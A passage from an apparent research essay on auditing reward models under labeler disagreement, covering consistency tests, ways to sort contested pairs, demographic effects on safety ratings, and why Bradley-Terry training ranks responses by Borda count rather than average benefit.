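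Their evidence that ignoring validity distorts results is less convincing. It comes from filtering PluriHarms labelers by an "inconsistency ratio". They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. The ratio does not use repeated questions, and a low ratio counts as consistent.

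However, Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A person who gives 5 to a harmless question about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one is judging well, but that difference raises their ratio. Someone who gives every privacy prompt about 80 because of its topic, ignoring what it asks, can get a low ratio. The ratio's variance was also more than four times as large between themes as between people, which suggests that the ratio depends more on the prompts than on who is rating them.

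The 13.2-point shift in harm ratings is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the labelers, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to the paper's appendix, the majority verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the other half did. The reported 18.6% of changed verdicts appears to be the sum of these, 28 prompts or 18.7%. If so, keeping only the more consistent half, the filter a developer might use, changes 11% of verdicts. Nearly two thirds of the prompts also come from the middle of the intended harm range, where a small shift in ratings can easily reverse a majority.

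Even an 11% change matters, because the labelers who pass the filter rate prompts as more harmful, so filtering makes the verdicts stricter. Permissive labelers may be more confused, or the ratio may be biased against them, for example because strict labelers rate whole topics near the top of the scale, where ratings have little room to vary. We can't tell which from these data. Either way, a developer who applied the filter as quality control would also change the reference population. Comparing demographics before and after filtering would probably not reveal this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics barely predict the ratio. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

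So validity checks can't be entirely separate from the choice of whose judgments count. An auditor can limit the problem by using repeated items to classify pairs, and by removing people only if they fail on pairs with an obviously better response. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 5%, a $5,000 labeling job costs another $250. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone clicking at random, but not to rank the others, since a person whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from about 62% to 98%.

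### Different readings and stated reasons

Repeat tests miss labelers who consistently read a prompt in an unusual way, but an auditor can supply the missing information and see whether the disagreement goes away. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this with follow-up questions and answers. They might add, for instance, that the user asking "Is coffee good for you?" has hypertension. They compared three pairs of chatbots on 100 examples each, with three people judging each example.

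When labelers saw the context but judged the same responses, agreement with the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the chatbots also saw the context and wrote new responses, agreement rose by 3.0 to 8.7 points, and only the largest increase was significant. So missing context seems to explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

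Context added to test whether labelers read a prompt differently should specify only what the user is asking. Malaviya and colleagues included details such as the preferred length, the tone and the user's political views. If an auditor tells labelers that the user wants a short answer, a disagreement about length will disappear even though the labelers understood the request and differed only in taste.

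Another approach is to have labelers explain their choices and review the explanations later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four labelers gave a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, anonymized and including their own. They upheld 88.6% of their own. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like measure for more than two labelers. So some of the disagreement came from mistakes that labelers recognized themselves. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen items on which earlier labelers disagreed. Preferences, such as taste in jokes, may be harder to review this way because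 labelers can't check them against logic.

People's explanations can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some defended the choice with details found only in the rejected response. Other explanations matched the original choice, so participants had not always lost track of what they preferred. The page showed only one response, which made the swap hard to spot. An auditor should therefore ask for reasons while both responses are on the screen, and use the answers as suggestions about what to test next.

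### Choosing between two acceptable responses

Labelers may disagree on some pairs only because the form required them to pick a winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 Malaysians. Their 107 prompts covered subjects on which Malaysians' backgrounds might affect their views, such as religion and language policy. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three AI responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one response. On a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

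Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted response. The observed 79% therefore adds little information beyond the overall acceptance rate.

The individual judgments are more useful. Each participant's verdicts on the three responses to a prompt form three pairs, for 963 pairs in all. The published counts imply that the participant accepted both responses in 41% of these pairs and neither in another 11%. A forced choice would still have recorded a winner in each of those pairs. Two people who accept both responses can then appear to disagree because one of them slightly prefers the shorter text.

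Nobody in the study made forced choices, so it can't show how often this happens, and someone who accepts two responses may still strongly prefer one. The instructions also told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many responses as they liked, which may have encouraged them to accept more. On sensitive prompts, the three responses sometimes took similar cautious positions. Chua and colleagues also say that 20 people can't represent Malaysia.

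If group B in the 60/40 example finds group A's choice acceptable on every contested pair, the agreement gap is still 30 points, but nobody gets a response they object to. An auditor can check for this by asking labelers whether each response is acceptable, as well as which is better.

### A procedure for sorting contested pairs

Running every test on every contested pair would be too expensive, so the auditor should draw a random sample. With 200 pairs, the estimated share in each category is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The people sorting the pairs should not see the reward model's scores or which groups the labelers belong to, because knowing these might lead them to excuse the model's failures as noise. They can apply the following tests in order, stopping when one accounts for the disagreement. If a test resolves only part of it, they apply the next one to the rest.

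1. **Error.** Check the responses for false claims, broken code and similar faults. Show the labelers what turned up, with both responses in view, and let them revise their choices. The audit uses the revised labels and reports how many each group changed. If a labeler knows about a fault and still prefers that response, the original label stands.

2. **Unstable answer.** Have the same labelers judge the pair again some days later, in the opposite order. If they differ from their own earlier choices about as often as they differ from each other, the audit treats the pair as a near tie and doesn't count either ranking as a failure toward a group. A handful of labelers can't settle this for one pair, so the auditor should calculate $S$ over a set of similar pairs, such as all those involving creative writing.

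3. **Different reading.** Ask labelers what they think the user wanted and what they took "better" to mean. Then fix one meaning and have them choose again between the same responses. If they now agree, the audit turns the pair into separate test items, one for each plausible meaning, and scores the model on those. It counts neither ranking of the original pair as wrong. Where the instructions caused the confusion, it collects new labels with clearer ones.

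4. **Taste.** Edit the responses so that they match in length, format and tone but keep their content. If the disagreement disappears, it was about style. Style differences stay in the group agreement rates, because a chatbot that always writes for one group's taste does serve the others worse. The audit reports them on a separate line, since a user can often fix the problem by asking for a shorter answer.

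5. **Conflict of values.** The remaining pairs divide people over content. Ask whether the response they rejected would be acceptable, both for themselves and for someone else who wanted it. A person who likes short answers rarely minds if others get long ones, but a person who thinks a chatbot should not explain how to hit a dog objects to anyone getting that answer. If people accept the other response for others, the audit reports the pair with matters of taste. If they don't, it counts the pair in full, reports it separately, and states which rule it used to decide whose preference should prevail.

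People will sometimes differ on whether a disagreement is about taste or values, so two people should sort the sample independently and publish how often they agreed. Zhang and colleagues reached a kappa of only about 0.6, even with a list they had written themselves. The audit should also give each group's agreement rate before and after sorting, so readers can see how much the sorting changed the result. Pairs that the sorters can't place should stay in the group comparison as possible conflicts. This may overstate the conflict, but readers can see by how much, and they couldn't check those pairs if an auditor had dropped them as noise.

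## Testing whether disagreement follows group lines

Some disagreement usually remains after an auditor sets aside errors and unstable answers. Groups may differ from each other, as when older and younger labelers prefer different responses, or people may differ within every group. If the groups differ, the mix of labelers changes which responses are preferred overall, so weighting the labels matters a lot. If people differ as much within groups as across them, changing the mix has little effect, and a breakdown by group will miss most of the people the reward model serves badly.

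### Separating groups, people and items

Comparing the groups' average ratings isn't enough, because the groups may have rated different items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language in *Who and What?*. In one dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to react unusually to posts full of slang, misspellings or non-Latin script. Such posts had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, and the researchers attributed the result to that. Showing every annotator the same items avoids this problem.

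A few unusual people can also look like a group difference. A strict labeler who rates 150 prompts adds 150 high ratings to the group's average, but all of them are evidence about one person. The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, which gives groups, people and items separate terms. For labeler $i$ in group $g(i)$ rating item $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta_{g(i)} + u_i + v_j + w_{g(i),j} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

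Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\beta$ is how much higher or lower a group rates in general, $u_i$ is the labeler's own strictness, $v_j$ is how high labelers in general rate the item, $w$ is a group's particular reaction to one item, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The auditor treats $u$, $v$ and $w$ as draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each, first fitting the model without $\beta$ and then with it. If the variance of $u$ falls from 1.00 to 0.95, group membership accounts for 5% of the variance in strictness between labelers.

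Most published studies report $\beta$, but an audit of a reward model depends mainly on $w$. A group that rates every response 10 points lower still ranks them in the same order, and only the order and spacing of a reward model's scores have meaning. When labelers choose between two randomly ordered responses, $\beta$ is close to zero whatever the groups prefer. In the 60/40 example, the groups choose opposite responses on 30% of pairs, but neither favors the response shown first, so an auditor who fitted only $\beta$ would find no group difference.

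With repeated choices, the auditor can get a similar answer without fitting a model. Recall that $R$ is the chance that a labeler makes the same choice twice, and $M$ the chance that two random labelers agree. Let $W$ be the chance that two random members of the same group agree. Then

$$G = \frac{W - M}{R - M}$$

is the share of lasting disagreement that follows group lines. In the 60/40 example, $W$ and $R$ are both 100%, so $G$ is 1. If $M$ is 52%, $R$ is 90% and $W$ is only 56%, then $G$ is about 0.11, and nearly nine tenths of the lasting disagreement is between members of the same group. To check that $G$ isn't just chance, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among people many times and see how often a random grouping does as well. The shuffling has to move whole people, with all their choices, and not single ratings.

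Many existing datasets can't be used to test whether disagreement follows group lines. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, in which three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that decided it. When two annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", they had highlighted substantially overlapping words 73% of the time, so careless reading probably doesn't explain most of these splits. But the dataset has only three labels per post and no information on the annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers couldn't tell cultural differences from personal ones.

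### Ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings specifically to compare groups. They took gender-related prompts from existing safety and bias datasets and had a chatbot without safety training answer them, sometimes instructing it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five randomly drawn responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

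Their regression predicts a rating from country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, with a term for each participant and another for "context". They use that word elsewhere for the five instructions given to the chatbot, so the model may have no term for the individual response. Because they assigned responses at random, omitting that term would make the estimates noisier but wouldn't bias them toward one group.

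Seven differences were statistically significant:

| Raters | Compared with | Rating | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
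| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which is a difference in odds. As the last column shows, if half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, and politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to the toxicity rating.

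Of the 70 coefficients in the regression tables, seven are significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. All seven have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance would produce fewer than one, and three would remain significant after a strict correction for 70 tests. So most of these differences are probably real. But they are all differences in $\beta$, so they show that some groups rate more generously than others, not whether the groups would rank two responses differently. The five instructions offer a good way to test that, for instance by checking whether conservatives and liberals order the "Republican" and "equality" answers differently, but the regression includes no interaction between group and instruction.

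People in the same group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. None of these groups comes close to having a single view that a reward model could match. The small differences between the figures mean little. The 138 Black participants gave 690 toxicity ratings spread over 1,761 responses, so probably no more than about 100 responses had two Black raters to compare.

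### Training chatbots on one group's labels

The researchers then tested whether these differences carry over into a trained chatbot. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair matched a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one. They repeated each experiment on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

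Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' emotional-awareness ratings scored 0.049 higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives', and the difference between White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data can't explain the gaps. Training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

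The results don't show that liberal or White raters are better judges of emotional awareness, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the standard and two experts checked it on only 50 responses. If Black participants find different answers emotionally aware, a chatbot could improve by their standard and still score lower by GPT-4o-mini's. To settle this, each group would have to rate both the chatbots trained on its own labels and those trained on the other group's.

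The same problem affects the best-known result of the paper, a comparison of five ways of merging labels. The figures are changes in toxicity relative to the untrained models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

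Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But averaging, which also erases dissent, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging preserves information about the strength of the ratings. For example, two people who strongly agree and one who is neutral produce a different average from two who mildly agree and one who strongly disagrees. Majority voting discards this information and, with three raters and five options, often has to break ties at random. The amount of data also matters. Keeping every rating yields about three times as many labels as merging them, while training only on unanimous responses leaves little data because raters were unanimous on only about 15% of them.

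Two further experiments varied the label format and the training method. Using all five points of the scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several sampled answers against one another, reduced it by only 0.020. These effects are all similar to or larger than that of switching between men's and women's labels.

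Ranking methods by toxicity reduction assumes that less toxicity is better and that GPT-4o-mini identifies toxicity correctly. A chatbot that politely refused every request would score extremely well. An audit would need a measure of how well each merging method preserves each group's choices, which a toxicity score doesn't provide.

### Other evidence on demographic differences

Chatbot safety ratings make it easier to separate the effects of who is rating from the effects of what is being rated, because many more people rated each conversation. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection built for this purpose, with detailed rater demographics and votes broken down by group. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues analyzed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers (*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 2023). Their 252 raters came from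 the US and India, and 60 to 104 of them judged each conversation.

A model with terms for only the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The rater term already accounted for any lasting difference between groups, so the small increase doesn't show that demographics hardly matter. Alone, the added terms explained 28%, but that doesn't measure the effect of demographics either, because it includes the phase of data collection. Phase made the largest difference, and the last phase used new conversations with more unsafe content. An auditor would want to know how much the variance between raters fell when demographics were added to the model.

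Race and gender had no clear effect separately but did in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of reporting one were about half those of White men. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age but describe its direction inconsistently, writing in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

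PluriHarms has the cleanest design, since every participant rated every prompt. People who had experienced toxicity online or used social media often gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, income, religiosity and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or self-harm, explained 27%.

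The 2.3% is hard to interpret because it depends on the choice of prompts. The prompts were deliberately chosen to range widely in harmfulness, which guarantees a lot of variance between them. If lasting differences between people made up 10% of the total variance, then 2.3% would be almost a quarter of what any trait could explain. But the model used 13 traits and only 100 people, and 13 random traits would explain about 13% of the differences among 100 people by chance.

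The model that produced the 2.3% figure also had a term for the prompt but none for the person, so it treated 150 ratings from one person as independent evidence about that person's traits. If a tenth of the remaining variance lies between people, the true margins of error are about four times as wide as those such a model gives. Ten of the 13 traits were statistically significant, but fewer probably would be after correcting for repeated ratings from the same person.

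Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied a judgment closer to choosing between responses. They showed 1,000 people pairs of nearly identical online comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two different religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers used the 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, and at least ten people judged each pair.

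People without a bachelor's degree were more likely to want equal treatment. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for high-school graduates as for people with a degree, and 0.56 times as high for people who hadn't finished high school. The odds for Independents were 0.81 times those for Democrats. The odds for people aged 38 or over were 0.85 times those for younger people, according to the paper's table, but its discussion reports the opposite age result. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to personal opinions. This regression also lacks terms for person and item, so its results look more certain than they are, but the problem is smaller here because each person judged only 20 pairs.

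Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's answers. The model trained on a group usually did not predict that group best. For example, models predicted the answers of people aged 38 and over better, whichever group they were trained on. One likely reason is that most answers favored equal treatment, and older people gave that common answer more often, which makes them easier to predict. So a model's higher agreement with one group doesn't prove that it learned from that group.

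### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from the average behavior of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, argue that annotation research risks making this mistake. They took models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content and added layers shared by annotators of the same demographic group, but the layers did not significantly improve the predictions. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites similar evidence from an analysis of eight datasets, in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

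These results are good evidence against treating a labeler as a typical member of a group, but they don't show that groups have the same preferences. Orlikowski and colleagues trained their models on each annotator's own labels. Once a model has been trained on a woman's labels, adding her gender may not improve its predictions, even if women and men differ on average. But an auditor usually has to draw conclusions about users whose individual choices nobody has recorded.

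The results of Maurer and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because their model has terms for both annotator and item. In two of their four datasets, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found differences by age, gender, race and education. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these differences may have disappeared because their model has a term for each annotator. If so, the earlier differences were due to some unusual individuals rather than to group membership.

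The remaining effects mostly depended on the text. Hateful words influenced older annotators more than younger ones. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. To test how stable such findings are, the researchers split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics and analyzed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both.

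Their method deliberately pulls small and uncertain effects toward zero, so an effect that fails to appear may still exist. Still, the groups differ less in how strict they are overall than in how they react to particular content, which fits the earlier point about $w$. An auditor who finds no average difference between groups should therefore still test whether they differ on particular kinds of pairs.

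### How a small average difference can matter

A difference between groups that explains almost no variance can still decide many close pairs. Suppose people's average preference between two responses varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and individuals vary around that average by the same amount. Suppose also that there are two equally large groups, and one prefers shorter responses by 0.2 more than the other. Group membership then explains only 0.5% of the variance, yet the two groups' majorities choose opposite responses on 8% of all pairs and on 40% of the closest fifth.

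A weakness of this reply is that neither group has a strong overall preference on close pairs. If the full population is evenly split on a pair, 54% of one group prefer the shorter response and 54% of the other prefer the longer one. Whichever response the reward model ranks first, 46% of one group and 54% of the other disagree with the ranking.

But training can magnify a small difference, as in the 60/40 example. With the same starting point and the weaker of the two drift penalties used there, a chatbot trained on the first group's labels would choose the shorter response 83% of the time, and one trained on the second group's labels would choose it 17% of the time. Because the groups differ in the same direction on every pair, the first chatbot would become noticeably terser in general and the second noticeably wordier.

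Averages can also hide large differences on a few items. One conversation studied by Homan and colleagues consists only of the message "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot's answer, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Among US raters, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe. If two groups differed by that much on 5% of conversations and agreed on the rest, their average difference would be under 2 percentage points.

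Even on this one conversation, race would explain only about 12% of the variance in individual answers, assuming equally large groups. Yes-or-no answers vary so much within any divided group that the share of variance explained will look small even when the groups' majorities are clearly opposed. An auditor should therefore also report the difference between the groups in percentage points.

The example also shows how easily chance could mislead an auditor. It compares 23 Black raters with 25 White raters, so the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. If race made no difference and raters were evenly split on all 350 conversations in that phase of the study, about seven conversations would still show a gap this large. There is an obvious reason to believe the gap in this case, but an auditor who searches hundreds of pairs for the most divisive ones needs fresh labels to confirm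 the gaps found.

### Ways of forming groups

Auditors usually start with demographic groups, partly because a census provides the population shares they need for weighting, such as those by age and sex. It has no such data on people's taste in chatbot answers. There can also be legal or moral reasons to check whether a product serves a group such as older people badly, even if age predicts little about any one person. But a demographic breakdown misses disagreement within groups, which the alphas reported by Ali and colleagues suggest is considerable. For example, a reward model could agree equally often with men and women while failing a third of each group.

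Intersections, such as South Asian women, can reveal differences that cancel out in the broader groups, but they quickly become too small to measure well. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnic groups and three political positions make 90 combinations, so a study of 1,095 people would average about 12 in each. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters in total and estimated that those with at most a high-school education had 3.1 times the odds White raters had of reporting unsafe content. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which includes both slightly lower odds and far higher ones. Mixed-effects models can stabilize such estimates by pulling small groups toward what their members' separate traits predict, but this also makes them understate any real difference particular to a small group.

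Stated values come closer to the cause of a disagreement. In the dataset that Maurer and colleagues split in half, how much people valued "care", meaning the protection of vulnerable people from harm, was the only trait with an effect of its own in both halves. Specific questions predict even better. In the fourth dataset, the strongest predictors were whether an annotator was fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. But those questions nearly repeat the label, so they explain little about why people disagree. Broad values are also hard to use, because people may answer the questionnaire as unreliably as they label, and the auditor rarely knows how common each value is among users.

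Finally, an auditor can ignore backgrounds and group people by how they label. This can find divisions that no questionnaire covered. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score how unusual each label is, then describe each annotator by the quartiles of their scores. Their method can compare people who labeled different items, which ordinary clustering handles badly. However, someone much stricter than the language model and someone much more lenient could get similar quartiles. An auditor interested in opposing preferences would do better to compare people's choices directly, on pairs that they all judged.

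Clusters always differ on the labels used to form them. If labelers choose at random and the auditor groups them by their answer to one pair, the groups will differ by 100 percentage points on that pair and, on average, by zero on the next. The auditor should therefore form the clusters on half the pairs and measure the difference on the other half. If the clusters also differ there, the auditor should check whether any recorded trait predicts a labeler's cluster. If none does, the auditor has found a real division but can't tell how many users fall on each side of it, or recruit more people from the smaller cluster without having them label pairs first.

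## What a reward model computes when it averages conflicting labels

By the time an auditor finds that labelers want different things, training has already combined their labels into one score per response. Developers rarely choose how the labels are combined, since the method follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under idealized conditions this method is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

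### The theorem and its proof

Take one prompt with $n$ possible responses. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labelers who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and treat a response compared with itself as a tie, so that $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The Borda count of a response is its average share across all the responses:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

According to the theorem, if the reward model has no information about who gave each label, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

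The proof extends the earlier calculation for a single contested pair, where the loss had slope $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. With many responses, the slope of the loss with respect to one score $r_a$ is proportional to a sum of such terms:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)\big]$$

At the lowest loss, this slope is zero for every response. Adding the tie of $a$ with itself to both sides and dividing by $n$ gives

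$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = BC(a)$$

The model's predicted average win rate for each response matches the actual average, though its predictions may be wrong about particular pairs. This predicted average is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. When labelers are unanimous about some pairs, the best-fitting scores may be infinitely far apart. A small penalty on large scores prevents this and leaves the ranking unchanged.

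In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the last equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the labelers' rankings. Moving up one place in someone's ranking raises a response's count by the same amount whether that person finds it slightly or vastly better than the response it passed.

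They tested the theorem on artificial data. Each option had an average value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth the same to every labeler, while the rest were worth double their average to half of the labelers and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 level with one worth 0.4 to everyone.

### The college-aid example in numbers

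In the college-admissions example, suppose that the 80% of users from high-income families each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing information about the Pell Grant, and the other 20% each gain 10. Showing it changes the average benefit by

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

If all users choose the response that benefits them more, 20% of the labels favor the grant information. With only two responses to compare, training sets $\sigma(d) = 0.2$, so the grant information scores lower by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. The gain of 10 doesn't enter this calculation, so a gain of 10,000 would give the same result. If a chatbot starts by giving the two responses equally often, training with $\beta = 0.1$ turns the difference into odds of $4^{10}$ to 1 against the grant information, which then appears in about one answer in a million.

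Users may also choose less consistently when they care less, so the labels partly reflect how much they care. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with benefits as rewards. Users who lose 1 unit from the grant information still pick it 27% of the time, which raises its share of the labels to 41.5%. The reward difference shrinks to 0.34, but the order stays the same. A larger gain to the minority could not reverse the order, because they already choose the information almost every time.

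Each labeler's benefit from a response can be written as the average benefit plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training does rank responses by average benefit if these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, along with a mild technical condition. A higher average then makes labelers more likely to prefer a response over any alternative. The grant example fails the same-distribution condition because the deviations for the grant information are +8.8 for a fifth of users and −2.2 for the rest, while those for the alternative are all zero.

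Independence is also a strong assumption about real labelers. Someone who likes one short response more than most people do will probably like other short responses more too. The assumption fits random noise much better than it fits groups with opposing tastes. When it fails, the ranking doesn't always change, but an auditor can no longer assume that it follows average benefit.

Average benefit is a debatable standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences less weight hurts the low-income students in this example, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

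### Why comparisons can't reveal average benefit

Replacing the Borda count with another method doesn't solve the problem, because the labels lack the necessary information. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues construct two populations. In the first, half the labelers value response B 3 units more than response A, and the other half value it 1 unit less, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half value B 1 unit more and half value it 3 units less, so B is worse by 1 on average. In both populations, half the labels favor B. A method that uses only anonymous labels must therefore give the same ranking for both, which is wrong for at least one.

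*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with its benefit. Random inconsistency in people's choices therefore doesn't remove the problem. More labels don't help either, as *AnyRank* (2026) illustrates with simulated robot policies whose true performance is known. A policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest averages only 0.7, but it wins about 70% of comparisons against a policy that averages 0.85. A Bradley-Terry ranking therefore puts the worse policy first, and more data increase the statistical confidence in that wrong order.

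Some of the missing information would be missing even with a single labeler. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two chatbots that differ on only two prompts. One is better on the first, and the other is better on the second. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't show which improvement matters more, so it can't determine which chatbot is better overall.

An auditor who wants to measure average benefit therefore needs other data, such as repeated answers from the same person to the same comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who gain more from a response pick it more consistently, so consistency indicates strength of preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that with enough people, the number of repeats each person needs grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is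 the smallest difference in average benefit the auditor wants to detect. No method can improve on this logarithmic growth. Existing data fall well short of what is needed. An early release from LM Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average.

The proof assumes that every labeler is equally noisy, that the noise level is known, and that repeated choices are independent. In practice, a careful labeler with mild preferences would look like a careless one with strong preferences.

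The other option is to ask labelers how much better one response is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if labelers report their benefits as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the average. This requires people to use the scale in the same way, and the inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that even one person may not use it consistently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves a similar result for willingness to pay, which has a fixed unit. But the students who need the Pell Grant can pay the least, so their answers would understate how much the information is worth to them.

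These impossibility results don't say how much benefit is lost in a typical case, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit. Suppose that benefits run from 0 to 1 and that labelers choose according to $\sigma(\eta \times \text{difference in benefit})$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. The best response then has at most

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}\right)^2$$

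times the average benefit of the Borda winner. For $\eta = 1$ this is 1.17, so ranking by Borda count costs little. For $\eta = 10$ it is 25. Consistent labelers make the guarantee weaker because they pick the better response almost every time, whether it is moderately or hugely better.

### How a third response changes the winner

Ranking by Borda count can also go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Training therefore ranks red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colors, which makes blue the Condorcet winner.

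Solving the equations from the proof gives a red score 0.31 above blue's and a blue score 1.24 above green's. The model's predictions then differ from the labels on all three pairs:

| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red preferred to blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 78% |

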